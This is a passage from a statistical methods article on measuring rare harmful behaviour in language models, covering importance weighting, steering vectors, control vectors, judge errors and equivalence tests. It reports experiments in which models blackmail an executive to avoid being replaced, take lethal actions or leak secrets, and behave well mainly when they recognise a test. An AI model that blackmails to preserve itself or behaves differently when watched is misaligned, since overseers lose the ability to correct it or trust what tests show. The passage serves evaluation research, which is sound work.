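Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this problem under-coverage. They warn that searching for a model that produces the rare event more often can worsen under-coverage, because the search may settle on a few easily found versions of the event. Their method changes the sampled model's weights, not its activations, and penalizes large departures from the original model. In their most easily verified tests, for events rarer than one in ten million, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, after accounting for training.

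Even so, the remaining errors were large for a comparison between conditions. With GPT-2, a small early language model, and 128 samples per estimate, 95% of estimates for these events fell within an average of 1.2 orders of magnitude of the truth, a factor of about 16. Such estimates can help judge whether a failure is likely to occur once a day or once a decade, but they are much too imprecise to detect a halving of the failure rate.

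Under-coverage can also appear when researchers change the definition of harm after sampling. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* tested this with TinyStories-33M, a small model that writes children's stories, and a classifier that scored each story's toxicity. At a strict threshold, the estimate from Angell and colleagues' method was only 3% off. The researchers then lowered the threshold and reused the same samples.

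| Toxicity threshold | Rate from about a million plain samples | Weighted estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0044% | 0.0045% | 3% |
| 4.5 | 0.0066% | 0.0053% | 20% |
| 4 | 0.0122% | 0.0078% | 36% |
| 3 | 0.0289% | 0.0121% | 58% |

The sampled model had settings chosen to find the most toxic stories, so it rarely wrote the milder ones that counted only under the lower thresholds. Researchers who change the judge or its threshold should therefore draw new samples from a model chosen for the new definition.

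The study's own method, weighted ensemble sampling, avoids this problem by taking every token from the original model. It generates many partial responses in parallel and pauses at set points to group them by how likely they seem to become harmful. It then copies responses in small groups and drops some from large ones, adjusting the weights so that each group keeps its total probability. At the lowest threshold, the best version's estimate was off by 1%. For a different story prompt with a harm rate of about one in 80,000, the best version needed about half as many samples as plain sampling. To compare two conditions, researchers would have to run the method in each one.

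### Effective sample size and its blind spot

A common check for a few dominant weights is the effective sample size,

(Σw)²/Σw²,

where the sums cover the weights of the harmful responses. If 100 harmful responses all have the same weight, the effective sample size is 100. If 99 have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 99, it is only 4, because half of the total weight comes from a single response. In the failed first attempt at Owen's project example, 10,000 simulations had an effective sample size of 4.9.

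A low effective sample size is a reliable sign of a problem, but a high one is only weak evidence that the estimate is sound, because it reflects only the weights of responses that the sampled model wrote. In the example with direct answers and stories, the 500 direct answers have equal weights, so the effective sample size is 500, the maximum, even though the sample misses half of the harm. The estimated variance has the same limitation, and Chatterjee and Diaconis call it inherently unreliable for deciding whether a sample is large enough.

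The children's story experiments show the same problem. For the prompt with a harm rate of about one in 80,000, Angell and colleagues' method had an average effective sample size of 747, which would suggest an error of about 4%. But across 40 runs, the standard deviation of the estimates was about three times the true rate, and about a tenth of the runs gave an estimate of zero. The spread was slightly larger than plain sampling would have produced with the same number of responses.

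Repeating the whole procedure, including the choice of sampled model, can reveal this instability, but the repeated runs may all miss the same kind of harm. In an example from Owen, a random point counts as a rare event if either of its two coordinates is very large. An automatic search for a good sampler moved towards the region where one coordinate is large and ignored the region where the other is, so the estimate was only about half the true probability.

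Drawing some responses from the original model provides a further check and limits the weights. If a tenth of the responses come from the original, and the weights use the mixture's probabilities, no weight can exceed 10. Angell and colleagues instead mixed the two models at each token, which limits the weight of each token. These limits multiply across a response, so with a tenth of the probability from the original model at each token, the limit for a 300-token response is 10³⁰⁰, which is too high to help in practice.

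The plain responses also put an upper bound on the rate of harm that the method missed. If 3,000 responses from the original model contain no harmful stories, the rate of such stories is probably below 0.1%, by the rule of three. Ruling out a rare kind of harm therefore takes as many plain samples as the method was supposed to save. The design that draws half of its responses from each condition has the same limit, but its results are less misleading, because any kind of harm it misses is rare in both conditions, not just in a third model.

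### Matching the weights to the sampler

The weights are correct only if the probabilities match how the software drew the tokens. As with prepared answers, the probabilities must account for the sampler's temperature and any top-p cut-off. If the sampled model's cut-off excludes a harmful text that the original model can write, that text will never appear in the sample, however many responses are drawn.

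Small numerical differences matter more here than in ordinary sampling. If one program generates the responses and another scores them, and their log-probabilities consistently differ by 0.001 per token in the same direction, the weight of a 300-token response will be wrong by about 35%. A run at strength zero is again a useful check, since L should be zero for every response. Researchers also have to compare the log-probabilities the generating program recorded for the chosen tokens with those from the scoring program, to find out whether both used the same probabilities.

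Weights can also magnify a judge's mistakes. In the two-answer example, "Sure" has a weight of 0.002 and "Sorry" a weight of about 2, so one "Sorry" wrongly labeled harmful counts as much as 1,000 correctly labeled harmful responses. Reading the responses labeled harmful that have the largest weights takes little effort and can catch such errors, since a few of these responses may account for most of the estimate.

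## Errors that matching does not remove: control vectors in GLM-5's blackmail test

Matching and weighting can give a very precise estimate of how one vector changes one judge's verdicts, but that estimate can still mislead researchers about the concept they meant to test. The vector may act on something other than that concept, the altered responses may no longer make sense, or the judge may make different mistakes in the two conditions. Collecting more responses does not reduce these errors.

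### Steering against evaluation awareness

Anthropic has used steering to check whether its models behave well only because they recognize that they are being tested, which is known as evaluation awareness. According to *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no misaligned responses in Anthropic's pre-release safety tests, but in its reasoning it mentioned being evaluated more than 80% of the time. If a model recognizes a test, its good behaviour there is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

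*Tim Hua's Shortform* describes how Anthropic steered its models against evaluation awareness. The researchers built some steering vectors from pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they introduced a real or a fictional scenario. They took others from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's activations into individual features. Steering made Sonnet 4.5 mention tests less often and sometimes made misaligned responses more common, but different vectors gave contradictory results. In Claude Opus 4.5, steering also reduced mentions of testing but had little effect on misaligned behaviour. The system card Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.6, quoted in *Avoiding steering awareness by optimizing steering*, describes the effects of similar steering as modest.

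To interpret such results, researchers have to assume that the vector changes the model's belief about whether it is being tested, and that the change in belief changes its behaviour.

### A book on a shelf

In 2026, a team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, repeated Anthropic's approach on GLM-5, a model with openly available weights. *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests* (Smith), an AI-generated news summary, says the team used the scenario in which a model can blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. They steered at every layer at once and checked the model's scores on maths and tool-use benchmarks for signs of serious damage.

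Besides vectors for evaluation awareness, GLM-5's blackmail test used control vectors built from pairs of sentences unrelated to testing or safety. One pair was "She placed the book on the bottom shelf" and the same sentence with "top" in place of "bottom". The vector from this pair changed the blackmail rate about as much as a vector built from texts about evaluation and deployment. The model usually resorted to blackmail when steered towards the bottom shelf, but when steered towards the top shelf it never did and often stated that it was in an evaluation.

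The summary gives no blackmail rates, steering strengths or numbers of runs, so "about as much" could describe rates that differ considerably. But a change from usually blackmailing to never doing so is too large to be sampling error unless the team ran the scenario only a few times. The intended vectors also had unpredictable effects, which could reverse as the strength increased. One vector made the model mention testing less, but also made misaligned actions less common in the runs where it didn't mention testing.

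The team still thinks that Anthropic's experiments probably reveal real changes in behaviour under evaluation, but wants more work before anyone relies on them. The size of the bookshelf effect may also depend on steering every layer. Hua reports that Anthropic steered only the middle layer of Opus 4.5, which might disturb the model less.

### Random vectors as controls

Many studies use a random vector as the control. In a model with 5,000 numbers in each activation vector, a random vector of length one typically has a component of only about 0.014 along any given concept. A random control therefore shows whether a change of that size disturbs the model, but it is a weak test of whether the intended concept matters more than other concepts. The bookshelf vector comes from real sentences and is more likely to overlap with directions the model uses.

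Some random controls have had very little effect. Ong and colleagues found that one random direction changed a judge's score by only about 0.007 units, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. Gao and colleagues compared their vectors with five random ones of equal length. With the original answer letters, the standardized effect of steering relative to the controls ranged only from 4.84 to 5.06 across the five random vectors.

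But a random vector can also greatly change how often a model behaves harmfully. *Steering towards automated grading degrades alignment* describes steering Qwen3.6-27B with the difference between prompts that promised grading by a script and those that promised grading by a person. In the comments, a reader pointed out that the script prompts also promised a check for correctness, while the human ones promised a rating of overall quality. The reader rebuilt the vector, separated the type of grader from the grading criterion, and also tested a random vector of the same length as the original for comparison. The table shows how often the model took a lethal action or leaked company secrets in two test scenarios.

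| Vector | Lethal action at strengths −0.3 and +0.3 | Leaking at strengths −0.3 and +0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 14% and 84% | 34% and 92% |
| Script or human grader only | 32% and 74% | 82% and 90% |
| Correctness or quality only | 22% and 92% | 38% and 92% |
| Random | 54% and 36% | 94% and 48% |

Switching the random vector's sign changed the leaking rate by 46 points, compared with 58 points for the original vector. All the rates are multiples of 2%, which suggests 50 runs per cell. If so, the 46-point difference has a standard error of about 8 points and is not sampling noise. Of the original vector's two parts, the contrast between correctness and quality produced most of the effect on leaking, although the vector's name refers to who does the grading. The reader called the work rushed. It includes only one random vector, so it can't show how unusual a 46-point change is.

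The sign of a control vector is arbitrary, since researchers could just as well subtract "top shelf" from "bottom shelf". The effects of both signs, or of many controls with arbitrary signs, therefore tend to average near zero even if each control has a large effect. The random vector's two leaking rates average 71%, which hides the difference between them. Researchers should report the spread of the control effects as well as their average.

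### Variance between vectors

A confidence interval from a matched experiment describes the effect of the particular vector the researchers used. They usually want to make a claim about a concept, such as evaluation awareness, but other example sentences would have given a different vector for it. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built vectors from seven types of prompt. All seven types had the intended effect on average, but their vectors often pointed in different directions.

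Suppose that the true effects of different vectors for one concept have variance s². If researchers test V vectors on N prompts each, with separate prompts and untouched responses for every vector, the variance of the average effect is

s²/V + σ²/(V × N),

where σ² is the variance of the measured difference on a single prompt. More prompts reduce the second term but leave the first unchanged. The table assumes that s is 5 percentage points and σ² is 0.2.

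| Vectors | Prompts per vector | Total prompts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 5.9 points |
| 1 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 5.0 points |
| 10 | 20 | 200 | 3.5 points |
| 10 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 1.6 points |

Ten vectors tested on 200 prompts in total give a more precise estimate of the concept's effect than one vector tested on 20,000. Matching the two conditions reduces only σ², so it cannot bring the standard error for a single vector below 5 points. With one vector, researchers cannot estimate s, and the interval they report will leave it out. With five vectors they can estimate s roughly, but the 95% interval must extend 2.78 standard errors each way instead of 1.96.

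How much s matters depends on the claim. If a developer plans to use one particular vector as a safeguard, s² is irrelevant because only that vector's effect matters.

Researchers can look for signs of a large s before they sample any responses by comparing the activation differences from individual example pairs. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* reports that steering works better when these differences point in similar directions. If the directions vary widely, another set of examples would probably have produced a noticeably different vector.

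Comparing every vector with the same set of untouched responses adds an error that all the comparisons share. If that set contains unusually little harm by chance, every vector will seem more harmful than it is, and averaging over vectors will not remove the error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) reports this problem in tests of methods for running language models more efficiently. With one untouched response per prompt, the scores of different methods on the same prompt had a correlation of 0.49. Averaging two untouched responses reduced the correlation to 0.12.

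If the intended vector were no different from K control vectors, it would have the largest effect of the group with probability 1/(K+1). With one bookshelf vector as the only control, this would happen half the time. A result based on ranking alone therefore needs at least 19 controls to reach the 5% level.

### A direct effect on refusal

Even if every vector for a concept had the same effect, that effect might not depend on the concept. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) argues that a vector built to suppress evaluation awareness may overlap with directions that control refusal. If so, steering with that vector would make a model comply with harmful requests whether or not it changed the model's beliefs about being tested.

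They studied this with individual neurons instead of a steering vector. They found the neurons whose activations differed most between sentences in which a model mentioned being tested and the rest of its reasoning. They then fixed 5,000 of these neurons at their average values from the rest of the reasoning. In their main experiments, 12.6% to 51.8% of responses mentioned testing without this intervention, and it reduced that share to 1.4% or less.

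In QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, refusals also fell, even in responses that never mentioned testing. Written mentions of testing accounted for only 4% to 10% of the drop. When Feng and colleagues repeated the intervention without changing the component along the refusal direction, about half of the lost refusals returned, while mentions of testing stayed rare. The remaining loss may have come from unstated awareness of testing or from another effect of the intervention.

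Researchers can apply a similar test to a steering vector v. If r is a refusal direction of length one, they can steer with v − (r·v)r, which has no component along r. If the effect shrinks, that would suggest that part of the original effect came directly from refusal. If the effect stays the same, overlap with r does not explain it, but overlap with another direction still could. A single subtraction may not be enough, because describing refusal sometimes takes more than one direction.

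Feng and colleagues' controls also show why researchers need a control for each outcome they measure. Intervening on random neurons, matched to the selected ones in number and layer, had little effect on how often the models mentioned testing. But intervening on 30,000 random neurons lowered QwQ's score on a probe meant to detect unspoken awareness of testing. Before QwQ began reasoning, the score fell by 1.07, more than half of the 1.98 drop from intervening on the selected neurons.

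### Incoherent output

The July 2026 experiment that steered Gemma 3 12B between desperation and calm also tested a direction that distinguished runs that ended in blackmail from runs that did not. Steering against this direction changed the blackmail rate from 67% to between 53% and 60%, which was within sampling error. Ablating it from all 48 layers reduced the rate to 0%, but this was a false success because all 15 responses were gibberish, repeating the same few junk tokens until they reached the length limit. Ablating random directions also broke the model in three of five attempts.

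The author then scored coherence in every condition. At double strength, steering towards calm eliminated blackmail, and 73% of the responses stayed coherent. Four random vectors of the same size left no coherent responses. This suggests that the calm vector had a more specific effect than damaging the model, but the random vectors give no meaningful blackmail rate for comparison. A more useful control would cause the same loss of coherence as the calm vector, even if it had to be smaller. The cleanest result came at normal strength, where blackmail fell to 13% and every response was coherent, but it had no random control of the same size.

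Calculating the harm rate among coherent responses only can fail to correct the problem when harm is rare. Suppose an intervention breaks half of the responses that would have been harmful, perhaps because they involve long plans, and 1% of the others. In the running example, the harm rate among coherent responses would fall from 0.1% to about 0.05%, even though the intervention only broke text. About 99% of responses would still be coherent, so the coherence score would look reassuring.

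Researchers could rule this out just by counting incoherent responses only if the share of such responses rose by less than 0.05 points. Otherwise, they can test the intervention on harmless tasks that need responses of similar length and complexity. If the model can no longer complete those tasks, a fall in harm may reflect lost ability. Researchers can also read the incoherent responses, since some may begin a harmful plan before they stop making sense.

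### Judge error when harm is rare

Even if an automated judge has a low error rate, most of the responses it flags as harmful can be harmless. Suppose the true harm rate is 0.1%, and the judge detects 90% of harmful responses but also flags 0.5% of harmless ones. Now suppose an intervention halves the true harm rate. The last column shows the result if the intervention also changes the model's style slightly, for example by adding dramatic language, so that the judge flags 0.6% of harmless responses.

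| | Untouched model | Intervention, same style | Intervention, changed style |
|---|---|---|---|
| True harm rate | 0.100% | 0.050% | 0.050% |
| Harmful responses flagged | 0.090% | 0.045% | 0.045% |
| Harmless responses flagged | 0.500% | 0.500% | 0.600% |
| Measured harm rate | 0.590% | 0.545% | 0.645% |

The change in style makes harm appear to rise although it has halved. A rise in the false-alarm rate from 0.5% to about 0.545% would be enough to hide the real effect completely.

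A constant false-alarm rate also increases the sample size needed. Researchers would need about 440,000 responses per condition, instead of 47,000, to detect the fall from 0.590% to 0.545% with separate samples.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) argues that a judge's biases cancel in a comparison if they are the same before and after the change. That is reasonable if the model's style stays the same, but steering can change that style. In the experiment on automated grading, strong steering towards a human grader made Qwen stop putting its maths answers in the required box. The scoring program would have counted correct answers as wrong, so the researchers had another model read each attempt.

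Kaplan's own classifier always assigned replies that misunderstood the question to one of the available categories, even when the replies took no position. Excluding these replies left the main findings intact, but three marginal results were no longer significant.

Researchers can remove most false alarms by reading every flagged response without knowing which condition it came from. In the example, about 52,000 responses per condition would then be enough, and the judge would flag about 590 of them in total. Reading flagged responses does not reveal the harmful ones the judge missed. If steering made harm harder to recognize, so that the judge detected 45% of it instead of 90%, measured harm would halve even if actual harm stayed the same. To check for this, researchers can rewrite known harmful responses in the steered model's style and see how many the judge detects.

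### Null tests and known positive cases

Comparing the unmodified model with itself shows how large a difference the whole procedure produces when nothing has changed. Kaplan's drift study took two independent samples from each of 40 versions of two open models. The two samples typically differed by about 3 percentage points in how often the model turned down extra power or resources. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero for two of the 40 versions, the number expected by chance.

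A null test detects only errors whose sources differ between its two samples. Kaplan also found that the same unmodified model's scores varied by up to about 3 points between server instances. Two samples from one server would not reveal this variation. Researchers who run the unmodified model on one server and the steered model on another should therefore run the unmodified model on both.

The drift study also included a control similar to the bookshelf vector. Kaplan measured the effect of training on harmful medical advice by comparing it with training on correct advice about the same questions. In one model, training on correct advice shifted the internal reading for power-seeking without making the model's behaviour less aligned. This shift was about twice as large as the additional shift from harmful content. If Kaplan had compared the harmful training only with the original model,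 both shifts would have been attributed to the harmful content.

A test that correctly shows no effect when nothing has changed may still miss real changes, so researchers also need to try it on a known change. Kaplan trained models on different proportions of harmful advice to see how large a change the test could detect. When Qwen3.5-9B answered without step-by-step reasoning, its rate of aligned answers on the self-interest questions fell by about 5 percentage points when a quarter of the advice was harmful, 15 at half, 30 at three quarters and 43 when all of it was harmful. With reasoning on, the test detected no change when three quarters or less of the advice was harmful.

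*Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* provides a possible positive case for evaluation awareness. The researchers trained a model to use type hints (labels for the kind of data a variable holds) in its Python code during evaluation but not during deployment. Steering made the model act during evaluation as if it were deployed. Because the researchers know how the model behaves in deployment, they can check whether steering reproduces that behaviour. Testing a bookshelf vector on the same model would show whether an unrelated vector could also reproduce it.

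### Equivalence limits

To claim that a control vector has no important effect, researchers have to choose the largest effect they would consider unimportant and show that the true effect is smaller. A non-significant difference is not enough. At the usual 5% level, the 90% confidence interval for the difference must lie entirely within the chosen limits. The interval is 90% because the test checks each limit separately at 5%.

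Kaplan's study of cheaper ways to run models set an equivalence limit of 0.3 points on a seven-point quality scale before the main run. The drift study used limits of 5 percentage points and 0.3 points for reference but fixed neither before taking measurements. It reports the smallest range around zero that contains each 90% interval, so readers can apply their own limit. For Qwen trained on data that was three-quarters harmful advice, that range was 3 percentage points either way with reasoning on. The same model's rate of aligned answers was 30 percentage points lower with reasoning off, so an equivalence result applies only to the settings researchers tested.

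A limit of 5 points is too wide to be useful in the running example, where eliminating all harm would change the rate by only 0.1 points. To show that a control vector has less than half the effect of the intended one, the limit would have to be 0.025 points. If the control had no effect, separate samples would require about 274,000 responses per condition for an 80% chance of showing that its effect is below this limit. Matched designs help most with such small differences. If the control changed the log-probabilities of whole harmful texts with a standard deviation of 0.35, importance weighting would reduce that number to roughly 8,000.
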